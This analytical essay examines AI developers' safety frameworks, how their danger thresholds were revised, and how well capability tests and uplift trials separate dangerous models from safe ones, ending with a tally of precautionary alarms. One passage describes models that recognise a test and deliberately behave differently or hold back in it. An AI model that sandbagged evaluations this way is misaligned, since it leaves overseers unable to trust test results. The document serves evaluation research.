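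Readers could have taken the doubling in the new threshold to mean researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress as a whole. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, which makes ninefold growth overall. If researchers became twice as productive, and this doubled progress on efficiency but left the growth in computing power unchanged, overall growth would be 27-fold. That is a year and a half of normal progress in one year, well short of the 81-fold growth that counts as a doubling. Anthropic says the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, and it may have meant this all along, but the reading it confirmed sets the higher threshold.

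**Novel weapons.** In 2025 Anthropic's upper weapons threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, for instance by greatly speeding it up. Version 3.3 of its framework, in May 2026, revised the successor to this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.4, the model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists (perhaps hundreds of people). With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and deploy a weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19.

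The new wording is much more useful for designing tests because it specifies the team, the expertise it lacks and the scale of the harm. It also covers groups weaker than a state. But a model that only halved the time a state programme needed might have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one, so Anthropic has raised the threshold for that danger.

Anthropic has also changed the response it promises. It had expected the old threshold to require a higher level of safeguards, called ASL-4. It now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the level it applied to Opus 4, across a wider range of uses, and recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole. A less demanding response makes it easier for Anthropic to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, but the declaration also achieves less.

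A company can also keep the threshold and change the safeguards required once a model crosses it. On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic reduced the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could promise to stop a skilled and trusted employee from stealing a model. The timing still looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

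The promise to pause has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.4, it commits to delay in some situations, including when it has, or will soon have, a model over the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the commitment will seldom apply, because a company can rarely have clear evidence about its rivals' secret projects. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

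In 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, replied that these levels had helped people compare models. Neither level had triggered any important action, so dropping them did not change the threshold for an alarm, but outsiders lost a way to see that a model was approaching High. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying that it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions.

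Anthropic at least makes its revisions easy to find by publishing its old policies, marking the differences between many of them and keeping a list of changes. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the changes to the research and novel-weapons thresholds. Critics can therefore argue about the actual wording, though this doesn't prove the changes were right.

### Outside assessments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

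All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk their developers would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. This makes it very hard for an outsider to infer from a framework how its developer has balanced false alarms against missed alarms. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

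Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already named. A developer that tests only for weapons and hacking will miss every model that is dangerous only in other ways, however low it sets its thresholds. More sensitive tests for the named capabilities can't fix this, but open-ended testing might.

SaferAI gave these low scores by comparing a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure written promises rather than behaviour, so OpenAI's cautious treatment of Astra would add little to its score. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that readers couldn't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat.

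### What the laws require

Governments have started to make safety frameworks compulsory, but they leave most of the choice between the two errors to developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and submitting a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks them to define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what models can do. It also requires a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This goes further than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own framework, neither of which now states a numerical buffer. But companies still choose how high to set the levels and how large to make the margin.

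California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set the thresholds for them. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without meeting OpenAI's definition. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and closely follows the Californian law.

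The companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and addresses legal definitions elsewhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier.

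California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine is less than the lowest outside estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it penalises broken promises without setting a minimum standard. This favours vague frameworks, which make missed alarms easier to excuse. If a company had promised to "act as though" an uncertain model was dangerous, a regulator could check whether it had done so. If the company had promised to act only "if we determine" that a model is dangerous, the regulator would first have to show that the company had determined this.

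## How well current tests separate dangerous models from safe ones

A framework's rule for unclear evidence would matter much less if the evidence were rarely unclear. In the earlier example, the test had a d′ of 1.5, one in ten models was dangerous, and a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares that test with one with a d′ of 3.

| | d′ = 1.5 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96% |
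| False alarms among safe models | 41% | 11% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 19% | 50% |
| Loss per 1,000 models, using the best criterion for 20-to-1 costs | 572 | 175 |
| Loss per 1,000 models, using the best criterion for equal costs | 1,537 | 454 |

With the weaker test, a developer who picks the wrong one of these two criteria loses an extra 965 units. The extra loss falls to 279 units with the better test, and would be under 100 at d′ = 4. If tests were that good, people who favour early alarms and people who favour late ones would have little to argue about. But d′ values of 3 or more are rare in any field, and several faults in AI tests lower d′.

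### Why dangerous models score too low

A model's score depends on how much computing the testers let it use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the UK's AI Security Institute by raising the limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark whose usual limit is already about 16 million, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

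Scores also rose by between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark, when the researchers let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain makes the models look better than they are, because the researchers gave credit if any answer was right, and a real user might not know which one to trust. But a hacker often finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test that allows only one try will probably understate the danger.

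McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 practice hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, so even these generous tests gave only a lower bound on the models' hacking ability.

A tight limit probably hides more of what the most capable models can do, because newer models generally made better use of large budgets. That brings the scores of dangerous and safe models closer together, which lowers d′. If the limit took the same amount off every model's score, d′ would stay the same and a developer could lower the pass mark to match. Suppose the limit takes half a standard deviation off the dangerous models' scores in the worked example and leaves the safe models' scores alone. Sensitivity then falls from 90% to 78%, which more than doubles the missed alarms. The false alarm rate stays at 41%, so the developer sees no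 sign of the problem.

Testing a model without tools can also understate its abilities. A model that fails when it can only write an answer may succeed once it can search the web, run code and check its work. Researchers call this difference in performance an elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, argues that unless a claim about a model's abilities describes how the testers drew them out, it is really a claim about the test set-up.

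Refusals can also lower a model's scores. This happened on some biology tests when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, so the company used results from an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects that the earlier version has somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released one, which slightly reduced its confidence in the results.

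Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. This problem is harder to fix than a small budget or a missing tool, because a model that holds back in one test may hold back in all of them, and repeating the test would then reveal little more. The most capable models are probably also the best at recognising tests, so the problem would be worst in the models whose dangerous capabilities the developer most needs to detect.

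### Why safe models score too high

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every new model scores so high that the results no longer distinguish between models. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average of 22%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. At that threshold, every leading model triggers an alarm, whether or not it could help anyone build a weapon.

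Raising the pass mark wouldn't help much, because the remaining differences between models are too small to trust. Before Anthropic recently updated the software that runs this test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. With the new software, Mythos 5 scores 59% and Opus 5 scores 55%. Anthropic considers neither difference meaningful. Its most concrete tests of AI research ability have also saturated, which is one reason it has become less confident in calling the risk from automated research low.

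A model may also do well because its training data contained the questions. To rule this out, Anthropic uses problems based on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. On one of these, predicting and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 skilled people who had taken it. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the high scores. But Anthropic describes success on the task as necessary and not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so the test can no longer rule out that ability in this model.

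Other tests measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop one in which a model designs DNA fragments to get past DNA suppliers' order checks. Its automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would never produce a working virus, so it can cause both missed alarms and false alarms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, warns that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

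Knowledge tests also don't measure whether a person can use the information a model provides. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer. Those with a model had about 4.2 times the odds of answering correctly as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. The experiment did not test laboratory work, though a developer could easily take the result as evidence that the models would help novices in a laboratory.

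### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. This is the trial that Musheno's CSIS article mentions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

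Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported a long laboratory study with ambiguous results. It didn't name the study, but it probably meant the trial by Hong and colleagues, who thank four Anthropic employees for their help.

Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. On the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

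Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Forecasters had expected a much larger effect than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, they predicted 12% success on the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results.

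Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4, so it is also the closest thing to a check on the alarm Anthropic raised in May 2025. Its results suggest that the alarm may have been false, but the trial was too insensitive to settle the question.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, so it is a kind of sensitivity. Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of detecting roughly a tripling of the odds of success, while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. But so few people completed the tasks that the chance of detecting a tripling fell to about 73% (a d′ of 2.3). The chance of detecting a doubling was only 36% (a d′ of about 1.3, lower than in the worked example). To detect a doubling 90% of the time, the trial would have needed roughly 800 to 900 participants.

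Waiting for statistical significance also sets a high bar for raising an alarm. Suppose one model in ten doubles a novice's odds of success and the rest make no difference. A developer who waits for a significant result from a trial like this one is then acting as if a miss were about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the developer should raise the alarm when the group with the model does even slightly better than the other group. That rule would not have raised an alarm on the trial's main outcome, where the group with the model did slightly worse, but it would have on the pooled estimate.

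The trial may also have understated what the models could do. METR points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them, and that 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. A determined attacker might practise for longer, or use tools that others later build around a model. However, the participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice might not have made much difference.

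### Why the trial does not clear newer models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) suggests that wrong advice from the models was a large part of the problem, as well as the participants' lack of hands-on skill. The analysis, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, drew on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. If lack of hands-on skill were the only explanation, better models wouldn't help much, because no chatbot can supply that skill.

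The reanalysis focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to join together, a step that participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had asked for the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the other 44. Many of them had also asked for wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

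Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But a newer model could plausibly have doubled the number of successes on this task without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

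A trial that finds a model helps novices is also stronger evidence about later models than a trial that finds no benefit. If an old model clearly helps novices, a newer one probably does too, since developers seldom release a leading model that knows less biology than the one before. A null result becomes weaker evidence with each release, because the newer model may have gained the ability that was missing.

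### Developers' own trials

Developers' own trials are usually smaller and rely on written plans. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, listed one trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers. The list omits some earlier work, including a study OpenAI published in 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

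In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs and no background in weapons had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered it notable if people using a model averaged fewer than 1.8 errors.

| Group | People | Average fatal errors, out of 18 |
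|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet, but still fell far short of the pass mark. People with Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have affected the results. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, a trial that can rank a newer model below its predecessor is unlikely to separate a model just over a threshold from one just under it.

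Anthropic also asks experts to rate how much a model would help with a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. For Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found no more helpful overall than Mythos 5, two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Disagreement like this lowers d′ because it widens the scatter of scores. Averaging scores from more raters would reduce that scatter. If one rater's score had a d′ of 1 and disagreement between raters caused all the scatter, the average of three independent raters would have a d′ of about 1.7, and the average of nine would have a d′ of 3.

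Trials of AI research ability are at an even earlier stage. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This figure isn't directly comparable to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because METR compared two models on a single task, while the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole.

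### Why nobody can put a number on d′

To estimate a test's sensitivity, researchers need models that they know to be dangerous. If a test flagged three out of three such models, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that it was above 90%, researchers would need the test to flag 29 out of 29. The models would also have to be reasonably independent, and successive versions from one developer are not.

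Astra is a known positive for cyberattack, but most thresholds have none. Anthropic has put safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons on several models, but it still finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for those weapons. It added the safeguards as a precaution while the models' status was uncertain, so those models can't serve as known positives. Counting them as dangerous anyway would make any test that had helped Anthropic decide to add the safeguards look better than it was.

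The value of d′ also depends on where the threshold lies. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but it doesn't say how much help is significant. The laboratory trial had a d′ of about 2.3 if significant help means tripling the odds of success, and about 1.3 if it means doubling them. Based on the trial's pooled estimate, a tripling of the success rate on a typical task is unlikely, but an increase of a third is entirely possible. The same data can therefore be fairly reassuring or hardly reassuring, depending on how much help counts as significant.

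For novel weapons, the threshold's wording may even determine whether a model crosses it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below this threshold, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That might have been enough to cross the threshold under the 2025 wording, but the current wording requires that a model can replace a world-leading specialist, which Mythos 5 can't yet do.

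Developers could fix part of this without new science. Before a trial, they could state the smallest effect that would count as crossing the threshold and publish the chance that the trial would detect an effect of that size. For a d′ of 3 with a 5% false alarm rate, that chance would have to be about 91%.

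## Base rates and the share of alarms that are true

To judge how likely an alarm is to be true, even a developer who knows a test's d′ exactly also needs to know the base rate, the share of tested models that are dangerous. The lenient criterion from the worked example catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 41% of safe ones. The table shows the results of applying that criterion, unchanged, to 1,000 models at each of three base rates. As before, a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 20.

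| | 1% dangerous | 10% dangerous | 50% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 9 | 90 | 450 |
| Safe models flagged | 410 | 372 | 207 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2% | 19% | 69% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 0.2% | 2% | 15% |
| Loss when the developer follows the test | 430 | 572 | 1,206 |
| Loss with safeguards on no model | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss with safeguards on every model | 990 | 900 | 500 |

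At a base rate of 1%, about one alarm in 50 is true, and the developer would lose less by scrapping the test and releasing every model without safeguards. At 50%, two alarms in three are true, but a model that doesn't trigger the alarm still has about a one in seven chance of being dangerous, so the developer would lose less by putting safeguards on every model. The test, the criterion and the losses from each kind of error are the same in all three columns, but following the test makes sense only in the middle one.

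A developer can also move the criterion as the base rate changes. At a base rate of 1%, the best criterion flags about 3% of safe models but catches only 38% of dangerous ones, for a loss of 159. At 50%, the best criterion flags 89% of safe models, for a loss of 477. These losses are only a little lower than the 200 and 500 the developer could achieve with no test. A test of this quality is most useful when the developer is quite unsure beforehand whether a model is dangerous.

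### Alarms for rare events

Electronic fetal monitors record a baby's heart rate during labour, partly so that doctors can detect a lack of oxygen that could injure the brain. *Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996), by Karin Nelson and colleagues, examined how well the recordings predict cerebral palsy. Among 155,636 children born in four California counties, the researchers identified those with moderate or severe cerebral palsy who were single births weighing at least 2,500 grams, and compared them with randomly selected children. About one in 530 babies whose recordings showed suspect patterns (0.19%) had cerebral palsy.

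Nelson and colleagues called this a false positive rate of 99.8%, meaning that 99.8% of alarms were false, not that the monitor flagged 99.8% of healthy babies. In the table above, the false alarm rate is 41% in every column, while the share of alarms that are false falls from 98% to 31%.

When a condition is rare, even a very good monitor can give mostly false alarms. If one baby in 1,000 has the condition, and a monitor catches 90% of cases and flags only 10% of healthy babies, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be true.

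The false alarms led to unnecessary caesareans. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* describes a review of 13 randomised trials with more than 37,000 women, in which caesarean births were 63% more common with continuous monitoring than when staff listened to the heartbeat at intervals. *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* reports that continuous monitoring doesn't reduce deaths or cerebral palsy in healthy pregnancies, yet hospitals in the United States use it in at least 85% of labours. The low base rate explains why nearly all the alarms were false, but not why monitoring failed to prevent cerebral palsy. If doctors could have prevented the injury once warned, a few true alarms might have justified many unnecessary caesareans.

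Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found the same problem in cars. Engineers had built systems that detected most impending collisions and had low false alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would be true. Suppose one traffic situation in 10,000 is about to become a collision. If a system catches 99% of these and wrongly warns in 1% of the others, about 99 of every 100 warnings will be false.

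Neither example transfers directly to AI. Hospital and car alarms monitor huge numbers of cases, nearly all harmless, while an AI developer tests a handful of leading models a year, and a large share of those may be dangerous. Fetal monitoring is a reason to distrust sensitive capability tests only if dangerous models are also rare.

### Which models to count

A hospital can estimate how common cerebral palsy is by counting cases among births. To estimate the base rate of a dangerous capability in AI models, a developer first has to choose a reference class, the group of models it considers similar to the one being tested.

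If the reference class is every AI model ever trained, the base rate is close to zero, because most of those models are small or old. A developer learns very little about its newest model from them. Leading models released since 2023 are a better comparison, but many of them are still much weaker than current ones.

A developer could instead count only its own recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists five earlier models, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2-Codex, that the company had judged to be below its High threshold for cyberattack. A traditional rule for such cases, from the mathematician Laplace, is to add one imaginary High model and one imaginary model below High to the record. That gives the sixth model a one in seven chance (14%) of being High.

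Laplace's rule ignores the order of the models, but each was usually more capable than the last. A developer who takes this trend into account will get a higher estimate. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) similarly refers to an "increasing risk" that coming models would meet the company's weapons threshold.

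Suppose the trend suggests a 50% chance that the sixth model is dangerous. An alarm from the lenient test would then be true 69% of the time, compared with 27% at Laplace's 14%. If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, safeguards are justified when the chance of danger is above 4.8%, so the developer should add them after an alarm in either case. After a reassuring result, the remaining chance of danger is 15% at the higher base rate and 2.8% at the lower one, so only the higher base rate justifies safeguards. Two careful developers could therefore see the same reassuring result and make opposite decisions because they had counted different models.

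One company's leading models are all below a fixed threshold until one crosses it, and nearly all later ones are above it. The developer therefore needs the probability that a model has already crossed the threshold. "Base rate" is a slightly misleading term for this probability because it suggests a random mixture of safe and dangerous models.

That probability can change fast. Suppose a developer thinks the crossing is equally likely to come at any of its next ten releases. Before any testing, the chance that the first release is over the threshold is 10%, and the chance that the fifth is over it is 50%. Reassuring tests of the first four would lower that 50% to about 20% if the tests made independent errors, and by less if the same flaw affected all of them. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex in six months, with at least two other releases in between. A criterion that suited GPT-5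 might have been much too strict for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Models are also related to one another, so counting each one as a separate case overstates the evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex combined the strengths of two earlier OpenAI models. After the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* suggested that several companies' models may be getting better at hacking at about the same time, because of general advances in reasoning and coding. If so, ten new models from five companies are much less informative than ten unrelated cases.

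### Dangerous models and actual attacks

An alarm about a model is true if the model has the dangerous ability, whether or not anyone uses it to do harm. Attacks will be much rarer than dangerous models, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, gets past the safeguards and doesn't fail for some other reason. A year without an attack therefore doesn't show that an alarm was false.

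A developer should account for the rarity of attacks when it estimates the expected harm of a miss. Suppose a catastrophe would be 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1% chance of leading to one. A miss is then 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the developer should act when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 4.8%. If the developer also cut its estimate of that probability from 10% to 0.1% because attacks are rare, it would count the same fact twice and wrongly fail to act.

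Once a model is in use, filters and monitors screen for dangerous users instead of dangerous models, so the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a filter flags 99% of attackers and one in 1,000 innocent users. About 99% of the people it flags will be innocent. Correctly judging a model dangerous can therefore lead to many false alarms about its users, such as the interruptions to legitimate work that OpenAI warned of when it launched Astra.

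### Three unresolved alarms

The best-documented alarms under the companies' own frameworks are one from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. These exclude GPT-2, because OpenAI had set no threshold for it, and Anthropic's November 2026 finding on automated research, because it concerned future models. An alarm counts as confirmed if later evidence showed that the model was over the threshold, refuted if later evidence showed that it was not, and unresolved otherwise.

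In a passage reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic said it gave Claude Opus 4 AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. It had ruled this out for every previous model. It also ruled out that Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3 protections and that Opus 4 needed the next level up. Anthropic could therefore use its procedure to distinguish between some models, which it could not have done by treating every new model as dangerous.

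Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to settle the matter, so this alarm remains unresolved.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards. It treated the GPT-5 models as High in biology and has given later models, including Astra, the same rating.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for Astra. Because models refuse some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting each refusal as correct.

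| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passes. The pass on hands-on knowledge depends on an adjustment for refusals, which is probably fair. Astra was right on 86% of the questions it answered, so it would have passed if it had done about as well on the ones it refused. But OpenAI thinks that this test and the one on unpublished methods may be saturated. The virology test is the only one that Astra clearly passed and that OpenAI isn't considering retiring.

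OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". More than a year after the first rating, this alarm is also unresolved. It could become the first alarm that a developer publicly withdraws.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Before that, it had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid being noticed. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

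OpenAI considered these passes "necessary but not sufficient", because the tests were easier than real attacks. For instance, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder.

Some of the differences were also small. GPT-5.2-Codex had failed on consistency, but it scored 87% on the test of that skill, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well at finding flaws. The test of whole attacks also contributed to the rating, but on these figures GPT-5.2-Codex may have been almost as dangerous as its successor.

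It is also unclear whether this alarm was true, but later events limit how wrong it could have been. By 1 September, OpenAI had a model that it considered over the higher, Critical threshold. So if GPT-5.3-Codex was not High in February, OpenAI's models reached High within the next seven months, and at worst the company introduced its safeguards a little early.

### Astra

Astra is the only model for which a developer has sounded a precautionary alarm and later announced that the alarm was true. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it published this conclusion the next day. A model qualifies as Critical if it can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only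 a general goal.

OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks.

OpenAI then had to find out whether the alarm was true. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated, because the flaws were old enough that they could have appeared in the training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found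 and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, including an escape from the sandbox meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system, and within 12 hours it used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

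On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with additional safeguards.

Outside testing supports most of this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

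This is a gap in the evidence, since OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. If Astra could solve a third of such challenges, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 assistant agents, so Irregular may not have seen its best performance. Breaking into the official version of a major browser without human guidance is very close to what the definition describes. The alarm counts as confirmed, although two laboratory targets are few for a definition that requires "many", and nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the classification itself.

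### Counting the outcomes

| Alarm | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (ASL-3) | May 2025 | Unresolved |
| GPT-5 models, biology and chemistry (High) | 2025 | Unresolved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattack (High) | February 2026 | Unresolved, but at most seven months early |
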